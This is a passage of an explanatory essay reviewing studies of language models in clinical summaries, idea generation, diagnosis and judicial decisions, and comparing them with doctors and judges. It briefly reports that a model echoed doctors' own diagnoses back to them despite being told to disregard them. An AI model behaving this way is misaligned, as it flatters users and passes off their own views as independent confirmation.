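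Some of these changes are harmless. "Coffee did not increase" and "coffee does not increase" mean nearly the same to most readers. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. But a doctor reading about dulaglutide needs to know that the trial lasted six months. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2025), that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified claims differently, so a writer can't rely on readers to supply the missing limits.

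Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, on models that are now old, but a more recent test suggests that the weakness remains. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) changed single terms in radiology reports and checked whether summaries written for patients changed to match. When the term was "suspicious", GPT-5-mini's summary failed to reflect the change in 24 of 46 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 27 of 46. The use of plain language for patients probably explains part of this, since "suspicious" is an alarming word, but the word may also prompt a patient to keep a follow-up appointment.

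### Whether newer models do better

Newer models seem to invent much less. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built fictional patients from medical exam questions, so they knew what was wrong with each one. They then wrote records for these patients that physicians couldn't reliably tell from real ones. Ten models, including GPT 5.3, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, summarised the records of 200 of the patients. Every model had a hallucination rate below 1%, but the models left out 45% to 62% of the findings that the answer key marked as important, and up to 79% when summarising for one medical specialty.

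These percentages can't be compared with the 3.45% that Asgari and colleagues measured, because that figure counts omissions as a share of everything said in a consultation, including greetings, while Park and colleagues counted them as a share of important findings. Hallucination has probably fallen, but nobody has measured the fall by running old and new models through the same test. There is little sign of a similar fall in omissions.

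Reported hallucination rates also depend on how hallucination is defined. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, and only one study analysed the risk to patients. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict definitions count ordinary clinical inference as hallucination. If a patient describes a tight chest on the stairs and the note records "chest tightness on exertion", a strict marker might count that as invented, though most doctors would consider it good note-taking. In the radiology test, two radiologists who marked the same summaries for hallucinations often disagreed.

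Some alarming results also come from tests that are older than their publication dates suggest. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* describes a 2026 audit report on 20 AI scribes. In simple simulated consultations, nine invented information and 17 missed details about mental health. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) points out that the scribes were tested before the province recommended them to doctors in 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how they perform now.

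### Choosing what to keep

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is something missing that should have been included, and somebody has to decide what that is. The UC Davis survey defined an omission as information that the doctor would have included in her own note. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, also says that deciding what a clinical note can safely leave out requires judgement, while transcription requires fidelity to what people said.

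The physicians' scores in *Synthetic Hospital* show how far such judgements can differ. Seven physicians summarised the records of 13 of the patients, and Park and colleagues marked them against the same answer key. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a summary includes most of the findings in the key and little else. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.55, and the physicians averaged 0.05. The physicians did understand the patients, since they listed each patient's diagnoses about as well as the best model. They probably wrote short summaries of what they would want to know, while the key rewarded thoroughness and listed 20 findings for one patient. A figure like "omits half of the important findings" therefore depends heavily on who wrote the key.

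One reply is that people can make many of these choices in advance and write them down. The improved prompts at Tortus did this by specifying allergies and negative findings. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* goes further, with a list of what matters in heart failure and a link from each key detail to its place in the record. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. Hospital doctors designed the discharge summary format for a tool that Stanford introduced in August 2025, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. In these systems, the model still selects what to include, but it follows a doctor's judgement about what matters.

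How well summarising works depends on whether anyone can foresee what will matter. Suppose a woman spends four days in hospital with pneumonia. A scan confirms it and also shows a 9 mm nodule in the other lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months. She recovers on antibiotics. A summary that covers only the pneumonia, the drugs and her recovery is a fair account of her stay. But her GP now has to arrange the second scan, and the summary doesn't tell him about the nodule, which could be an early cancer. At UC Davis, a note that left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed got the highest severity rating.

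A written rule to list every recommended follow-up should prevent this omission nearly every time, because the radiologist has already judged that the nodule matters and recorded that judgement.

The problem is harder in law. Suppose a tenant loses a hearing that was almost entirely about rent arrears. Deep in the file, a neighbour's statement about noise mentions accepting the landlord's notice for the tenant on the 9th. The tenant's new solicitor asks a model to summarise the case for an appeal. The summary includes the arrears, the payments and the judge's reasons, but leaves out the neighbour's statement. The omission is reasonable given what the hearing was about, but the appeal depends on whether the notice arrived in time, and the statement is the only evidence of the date.

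The solicitor could have asked for the date each document arrived, but only if she already suspected that dates mattered. Lawyers often get an idea for an argument by coming across an odd fact, and if the summary omits that fact, they may never think of the argument. A strong current model might well keep the date, because notice periods matter in many eviction cases. That choice would be a legal judgement about what could win the appeal, and the model would probably do worse when the winning argument was unusual. The same risk supports the rule that judges must read the underlying documents themselves.

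Summarising takes judgement about what to leave out, even when every sentence in the summary is true. It is closest to clerical work when the reader can specify what she needs, such as a list of current medicines or a timeline of rent payments. A reader who sees only the summary delegates part of her decision, and she delegates more of it the more the decision depends on something that nobody has yet thought to look for.

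### People leave things out too

Summaries written by people also contain errors and omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each. Their own best round of model-written notes in the record-system format averaged about two omissions, none of them major. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omission as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. In the discharge study, all of the physicians' most dangerous errors were omissions.

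People still tend to leave out less than models do. Physicians omitted half as much as GPT-4 Turbo in the discharge study, and reviewers rated the Dutch physicians' summaries as more complete. In the Tortus study, clinicians' notes from the same kind of transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. These comparisons all used models from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since, particularly with prompts that ask for completeness. The physicians' scores in *Synthetic Hospital* suggest that models omit less, if one accepts its answer key.

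People also decide what to leave out of a summary, and sometimes they decide badly. But a hospital doctor or a trainee solicitor can often explain why she left something out, so a GP can ring the doctor about a scan missing from her summary. A model can search the notes again if asked, but it has no memory of the patient to add to them.

Without the model, though, there would often be no summary. The doctor with ten minutes and a 200-page record could not have read it all, and would have skimmed the last few letters instead. A summary that misses some important findings may well be better than that. She gets the most from it by using it to decide which parts of the record to open, and by asking the man about his weight even though the summary doesn't mention it.

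## Exploring ideas and possibilities

To explore ideas, a person asks a language model for possibilities and then decides for herself which to pursue. A doctor might ask what could cause a symptom, and a solicitor might ask for counterarguments or questions to put to a witness. Neither needs the answer to be complete or even mostly right.

A language model can be worth using for ideas even at an error rate that would be unacceptable in a summary, because a bad suggestion takes little time to discard and one good one can win a case. Suppose a landlord's agent plans to testify that he inspected the tenant's flat in November and saw no damp. The tenant's solicitor asks a model for twenty questions to put to him. She has already thought of fifteen and four are useless, but the last is how he got in, and the tenant remembers that the agent had no key that month. Reading the other nineteen took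 the solicitor about two minutes.

A good list of suggestions needs variety as well as quality. If each of twenty suggestions has a 5% chance of being useful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is useful is about 64%. If the twenty are only five ideas, each worded four ways, the chance falls to about 23%.

Discarding a bad suggestion isn't always easy or harmless. A doctor who sees "pancreatic cancer" on a list may order a scan she wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and scans produce false alarms. She also has to be able to recognise a bad suggestion.

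### How good the ideas are

Companies that design products can likewise drop poor ideas and develop only the best. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. Young Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% or 49.3% for GPT-4's, depending on whether the prompt included examples of good ideas. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

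Nobody had to make or sell these products, though, and ideas can look better before anyone tries them. The best evidence on this comes from two linked studies at Stanford. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited over 100 researchers who work on language and computing to write research ideas and review others without knowing which came from a model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

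Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study, 24 by the model and 19 by experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers had expected the model's ideas to score 6.0 for effectiveness, but the finished projects scored 4.1. The experts' ideas scored 4.8 both times. The model's ideas scored below the experts' on every measure after being carried out. With so few projects, that difference could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why the scores for the model's ideas fell more than those for the experts' ideas.

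Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, so even experts had trouble telling from a written proposal which ideas would succeed. Some bad ideas in this study took 100 hours of work to rule out. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Ideas from current models may well turn out better, but they may be no easier to judge from a proposal. Doctors can often check an idea quickly, as when a blood test rules out an overactive thyroid in a day, but a solicitor may not learn that a clever argument doesn't work until the hearing.

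The solicitor could also ask the model to sort her list, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which models reviewing scientific papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers. A model that sorted her list this way might well drop the unusual question about the key.

### Many people, the same ideas

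*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for up to five starting ideas. Readers rated this group's stories 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how publishable they seemed) than stories by people without access. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories by people with access were also more alike, because the writers tended to stay close to GPT-4's suggestions.

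Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found a more extreme case in 2025 among ideas for a toy made with a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with other people's, while the ideas from people working without it were all distinct. Nine participants using ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 comparisons. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that this was unsurprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". People who type similar requests into the same model are sampling from nearly the same probabilities.

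Overlap between a model's answers to different users matters more when someone wants an independent view. A solicitor with one client may not care whether other solicitors get the same twenty questions. But if a GP refers a patient to a specialist and both consult the same model, the specialist's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and a disease missing from one list of possible diagnoses will probably be missing from the other.

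Newer models can produce more varied ideas, but not reliably. Terwiesch and colleagues gave sets of product ideas higher scores the more the ideas differed in meaning. The students' ideas scored 0.77 and those from the original GPT-4 about 0.59. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2024, reached 0.76, but o3-mini, from 2025, scored only 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organisers. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.76, which was not significantly different from the students' score. Giving the model different personas or design constraints also increased variety. Asking for one idea at a time in separate sessions greatly reduced it, presumably because the model then gave one of its most probable ideas each time.

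When variety falls, some of the lost ideas are bad ones. The students' ideas that were furthest from anything GPT-4 proposed tended to attract fewer buyers. This makes the loss less worrying for a shop than for a doctor, since an unusual explanation that is wrong for nearly every patient may be right for the one she is treating. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that 1,000 ideas from a model covered almost as much ground as the students' ideas, with some areas still hard to reach, but no doctor will read that many possible diagnoses.

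### Rare diseases

Exploration should be especially useful for rare diseases, because a doctor can't consider a disease she has forgotten or never heard of. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopaedic physicians in China 40 written cases, each describing a different rare disease. The physicians first diagnosed all the cases alone. For each case, they then saw a main diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that these might be wrong, and diagnosed it again.

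Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among the 27 mid-level physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among the 15 senior ones. No physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. But the study was unlikely to detect that kind of harm, because most physicians in both groups had already missed the four cases the model got wrong.

One of those four was asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a disorder of bone growth that leaves a child with a narrow chest. The model's main diagnosis was wrong, but the right one was among its alternatives. After seeing the list, most of the senior physicians got the case right and most of the mid-level ones still didn't. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the idea that a list helps most when the reader knows enough to judge the diagnoses on it.

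The before-and-after design makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. The physicians saw the same cases twice on the same day, and no comparison group took a second look without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. They couldn't consult books or websites in either round. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, so the study compares the model with unaided memory. The cases had no X-rays, which orthopaedic physicians rely on, and the model's training data may have included similar descriptions. The gain over ordinary practice is probably smaller than 25 percentage points.

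### Gaps in the list

Li and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although all three models had named the right disease first equally often. When ChatGPT or Gemini got the main diagnosis wrong, the right disease wasn't among its alternatives either. A doctor using either model would then have seen six plausible diseases and had no sign that the right one was missing.

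A missing explanation for a patient's symptoms is harder to detect than an omission from a summary, because no record contains every possible explanation. The doctor can ask the model for more explanations or ask a different model, and either may help, but she still won't know when to stop asking.

A model's list of ideas can also change which ideas a person comes up with on their own. If a GP reads that a man's tiredness and weight loss suggest diabetes, depression or an overactive thyroid, he will probably ask the man about thirst, mood and sweating. He may not ask about a change in bowel habit, which could point to cancer. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment with 75 people in which a person and a model together produced better results than a person alone. But the people who used a model didn't come up with better ideas themselves, and may have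 come up with fewer. Relying on the model to save effort is reasonable when its ideas are good, but it leaves the person with fewer ideas of their own to cover what the model missed.

### Asking first or thinking first

Writing one's own list before asking the model seems an obvious precaution. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people came up with points to support a claim about health. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three points before they could use it. The second group's points overlapped less with the model's (0.65 against 0.90 on a measure of shared wording), and its members felt more ownership of their points. They also averaged more points (5.6 against 3.9), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the three-point minimum may explain some of it. The variety of each person's points didn't differ significantly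 between the groups.

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people started with their own ideas and refined them with a model. Their ideas moved further from the group's average when the model only asked questions, closer to it when the model made suggestions, and closer still when the model took the lead. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the solicitor could benefit from having the model question her about her case instead of giving her arguments.

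If anything, the medical evidence points the other way. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), which predates language models, tested 297 GPs on nine simulated patients. GPs who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient anything were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% of the time with no list. Those who saw a list only after making their own diagnosis were right 65% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than having no list. Doctors form their first few explanations within seconds, and these affect what they ask next, so a late list may arrive after they have stopped looking for other explanations. GPs who saw the early list didn't request detectably more information, which eases the worry about needless tests.

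But every early list in that trial contained the right diagnosis. The 69% therefore measures the benefit of a list only when it includes the right diagnosis, which nobody can guarantee in a real clinic.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order with a version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), giving seventy doctors up to six written cases each. The doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary resources such as Google and medical references. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

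One reason may be that the model copied the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. This happened even though the model was told to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who pastes in her own list and gets it back may take this as confirmation.

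She can avoid that by writing her list down and keeping it out of the prompt. She then has two lists made separately and can see anything on hers that the model didn't mention. Cases in the trial took only about a minute longer on average when the doctor went first, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When she has no idea what is wrong, she loses little by asking the model straight away.

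### Taking the first item

A user who accepts the first item on the model's list because it is ranked first has moved from exploring possibilities to delegating a judgement. If the GP asks what could explain the man's tiredness and weight loss, and starts treating him for depression because it is listed first, the GP has delegated the diagnosis to the model, even though he asked only for possibilities.

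Ranking makes this easy to do. Kostopoulou and colleagues put their lists in random order because they thought doctors might ignore diagnoses near the bottom. A ranking by probability also may not match the order in which the GP should rule out diagnoses. Bowel cancer might be fifth on the list but the first to rule out, because missing it would do the most harm. The GP could ask for an unranked list, or for the dangerous causes separately from the common ones, but he still has to decide which to pursue and be able to justify his choice from the man's history.

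An observer often can't tell which of these a doctor has done. Li and colleagues recorded only each physician's final diagnosis, so a physician who weighed all six diseases and one who copied the first look the same in their data. The model's first diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40 cases, so a physician who copied it every time would have scored 90%, above the average for either group.

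## High-stakes judgement and how well models do it

If a physician could have scored higher by copying a model's first answer than by thinking about the case, it isn't obvious why the physician should decide. Professional bodies usually reply that high-stakes judgement is a different kind of work from drafting or listing ideas. But several things can make a judgement high-stakes, and models handle some much better than others.

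### Stakes and difficulty

The features that make a judgement high-stakes don't always occur together:

- severity, or how bad the outcome could be (the tired 61-year-old could die of a cancer that his doctor finds too late)
- reversibility (a tenant who gives up her home in a settlement can rarely get it back)
- uncertainty about the facts or about what will happen
- conflict of values, where people who agree on the facts could still reasonably choose differently
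- duties owed to the person affected, such as a solicitor's duty to follow her client's instructions on whether to settle

Some high-stakes tasks are easy. People with arthritis often take a low dose of methotrexate once a week, and a GP can renew the prescription in ten seconds, with no real uncertainty or conflict of values. But writing "daily" instead of "weekly" could kill the patient, and some people have died after taking it daily by mistake. Mistakes on hard tasks can also be harmless. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes very hard diagnostic puzzles based on real patients, and a doctor who guesses wrong hurts nobody, because the patient has already been treated. A model's success on hard puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to use where mistakes do harm.

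Uncertainty and values also play different parts in a decision. Suppose the tired man has cancer with probability $p$. Let $B$ be the benefit of an urgent referral if he has it, and $H$ the harm if he doesn't, which includes the worry, an unpleasant test and an appointment that someone else needed. Urgent referral is better on average when $pB>(1-p)H$, which means

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

A model may well estimate $p$ better than the GP. But $B$ and $H$ depend on how much people mind different harms, which medical knowledge can't settle. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, based its 2015 guideline on suspected cancer on a risk threshold of about 3%. Under this simple formula, that threshold makes one timely referral worth about 32 needless ones. A committee made that trade-off for everyone, but a man who dreads a colonoscopy might reasonably make a different one. Most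 tests of models measure how well they estimate $p$.

### Weizenbaum and Smith

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar distinction fifty years ago. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle hand to a machine once someone has set the goal, while choosing comes from judgement and includes setting the goal itself. In the referral example, comparing $p$ with the threshold is deciding, and weighing $B$ against $H$ is choosing.

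The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation, and computers can be far better at it than people. Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, gives the example of chess programs that can beat any human player. Smith's summary for the University of Copenhagen's *Reckoning and Judgment* describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. On Smith's view, a diagnostic program has no stake in whether the patient lives, just as a chess program has no stake in the game.

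One objection is that Weizenbaum and Smith were describing the machines of their day. Weizenbaum knew programs that followed rules a programmer had written out. Smith wrote three years before ChatGPT, and limited his claim to AI "as currently conceived". A current language model can ask a patient what frightens her about a test, take the answer into account and write a justification that most ethics committees would accept. Smith's defenders can reply that this is still reckoning, because computing the next token involves no commitment to anything. They may be right, but then the lack of judgement no longer predicts any particular mistake, and knowing about it does little to help a hospital choose between an accurate model and a careless doctor. Many decisions that people make when tired would also fail Smith's standard. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*,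 calls Smith's conception highly idealised. She accepts that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but thinks it leaves unclear when and how to deploy AI.

Weizenbaum's argument was mainly about what computers ought to do, so progress in AI weakens it less. He thought it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer. But he also claimed that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, which is a prediction about their abilities.

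Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, offer a newer argument for keeping judgement with doctors. AI systems learn from populations, so a positive result can't establish whether a particular patient is a true positive or a false alarm, and they conclude that clinical judgement must bridge the gap. This argument seems to apply to doctors too, since a doctor's experience also consists of other patients and she can't be certain about the next one either. She often knows things the model doesn't, such as how ill the patient looked when he walked in. That is a good reason to listen to her, but it would no longer hold if the model had the same information.

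### Diagnosing written cases

The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 US doctors an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A random half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked these answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

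The model alone outscored the doctors who were using it. However, the 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, and the researchers had refined their prompt, while the doctors wrote their own. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. Some of the gap probably reflects this unfamiliarity, which training could fix. Still, half the doctors had access to the model, and it barely changed their scores.

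Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran a broader set of tests, mostly on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. On 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* puzzles, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time. In five other cases, the task was to decide what to do next for the patient, which is closer to judgement than naming a disease, and the model's median score was 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, doctors scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% with ordinary resources. Experts wrote the marking scheme, so the result shows that the model agrees with a panel of experts more often than individual doctors do. This is valuable evidence, but it can't show that the panel made the right trade-offs for a given patient.

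The most realistic test used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using what the record contained at that point. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
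|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model performed best relative to the physicians when the least information was available. The notes were real and nobody had cleaned them up, so this is evidence against the common belief that models need a tidy case. But the comparison included only two physicians, who had to work from the records without seeing the patients. The scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time before resolving their differences.

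Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly decide which patients to see first, whether to admit them and what to do immediately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticises the press release for claiming that the model had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions", when the model had been giving second opinions on diagnosis. The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported "superhuman" performance in every experiment, but the more carefully worded published version drops the term.

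The team also measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses o1-preview included, meaning the dangerous ones that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. Doctors had listed these diagnoses for 18 teaching cases. In the median case, o1-preview included 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians included. A model that is better at finding the most likely disease may therefore be no better at guarding against the most dangerous one, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

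All of these tests used text. Toma and Yusupov describe an imaging test in which five leading models from 2025 read a CT scan of a head. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed and put it on the wrong side of the brain. The distinction matters because drugs that dissolve clots can kill someone who is bleeding. A single scan can't establish an error rate, but the result is consistent with the weakness in visual perception that other tests have found. Toma and Yusupov also cite an evaluation in which several models did well on final diagnoses but worse when they had to list possible diagnoses from incomplete information. That is hard to reconcile with the triage result in Boston, though differences in the models or the scoring may explain the discrepancy.

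### Effects on patients

Written cases can't show whether patients end up healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that came closer to measuring this than any of the diagnostic studies. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' record system with or without a language model that read their notes during the consultation and offered advice.

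Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. The number of patients in each group varied a lot between clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none, and a large benefit is unlikely.

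Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the officers' consultations found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the model, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. This didn't clearly improve patients' health, possibly because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The experts may also have judged some plans appropriate because they were better written.

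The officers also left much of the advice unused. The experts looked at 1,000 cases in which the model had issued its most serious alert, and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. As in the trial by Goh and colleagues, much of the good advice had no effect. The advice was unsafe in about 4% of these cases, which raises the separate problem of accepting wrong advice.

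Without the model, these officers would often have no second opinion. It cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worth the price. The trial found no sign that the model's advice had caused serious harm.

### Models as judges

A legal decision is harder to evaluate than a diagnosis because it often can't be checked against a later fact. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran got around this by giving models the same invented cases that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

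*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether guilt required him to have directed his help at the crimes themselves. An earlier decision supported the conviction in half the case files and reversal in the other half. The files also portrayed the defendant either as a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or as one who mocked the tribunal. This difference was not meant to matter legally.

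The 31 judges didn't reliably follow precedent and were harder on the unrepentant defendant than on the remorseful one. GPT-4o followed precedent more closely, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy, and in a separate test told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges look beyond the rules to morality and policy. Neither prompt made it more lenient towards the remorseful defendant. When told to decide as a realist, it gave moral and policy reasons for the result it had already reached by following precedent.

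GPT-4o couldn't take in the full file, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier decision. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. Some newer models that read the full file did respond to sympathy, though one of them was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. The experiment is therefore also an example of how summarising can affect a decision.

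Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses an ordinary car accident. A woman was badly injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped these damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half the files the court was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident. In the rest it was in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original researchers took that to mean the state where both friends lived.

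GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each run 200 times and always gave the answer that the researchers had marked as correct. The 61 federal judges gave that answer 52% of the time. Older models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. Running one model 200 times is like asking one person the same question 200 times, so the runs measure consistency rather than agreement among many judges. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, but 52% is still a poor score if the researchers' answer is right.

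Some of the answers marked as errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Judges did sometimes get the facts wrong, most often about where the woman lived. But they also tended to avoid the cap on compensation. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the study's marking required it in 46%, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to take two-thirds of the compensation from someone so badly hurt, and used the discretion the standard gave them to avoid doing so. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota law has only one correct answer here, since its standard lists several connections for the judge to weigh.

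In 2019, shortly after the judges took part in the experiment, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the real cap as unconstitutional because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. The ruling therefore doesn't vindicate the judges' reasoning in the experiment, but it shows that courts sometimes change the rules they apply. A model that always follows the existing rule would contribute nothing to such changes.

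Posner and Saran conclude from the war crimes study that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the human judges. They reason that law students who took the same test decided much as GPT-4o did, and nobody would want students as judges. The comparison doesn't establish their conclusion. Students make poor judges partly because they have never run a trial or assessed a lying witness, and agreeing with them about one appeal doesn't show that a model has those faults. A defendant whom people tend to dislike also has good reason to prefer a judge who isn't affected by that dislike.

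The two studies show that the newest models apply a stated rule to stated facts more consistently than busy judges do. They can't show whether a judge should follow the rule when the result seems unjust, because the researchers could only mark answers against the rule. In terms of the referral example, the researchers could check answers about the legal equivalent of $p$, but not about the equivalents of $B$ and $H$.

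### People and models together

One compromise is to let a person decide with a model's help. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, all reported between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Tasks that involved creating content showed gains, but the gain was not statistically significant by itself, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

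When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor who reviews its answers improves the results only if she corrects more wrong answers than she changes from right to wrong. If she mistakenly overrules ten of the 90 right answers, she has to correct all ten of the model's errors just to match its accuracy.

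Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar split in 2023 among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. The team also set a business problem designed to mislead the model, in which the spreadsheet suggested one answer and the interview notes showed why it was wrong. Consultants without AI got this right about 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those with GPT-4. Graders preferred the GPT-4 users' written recommendations even when they were wrong.

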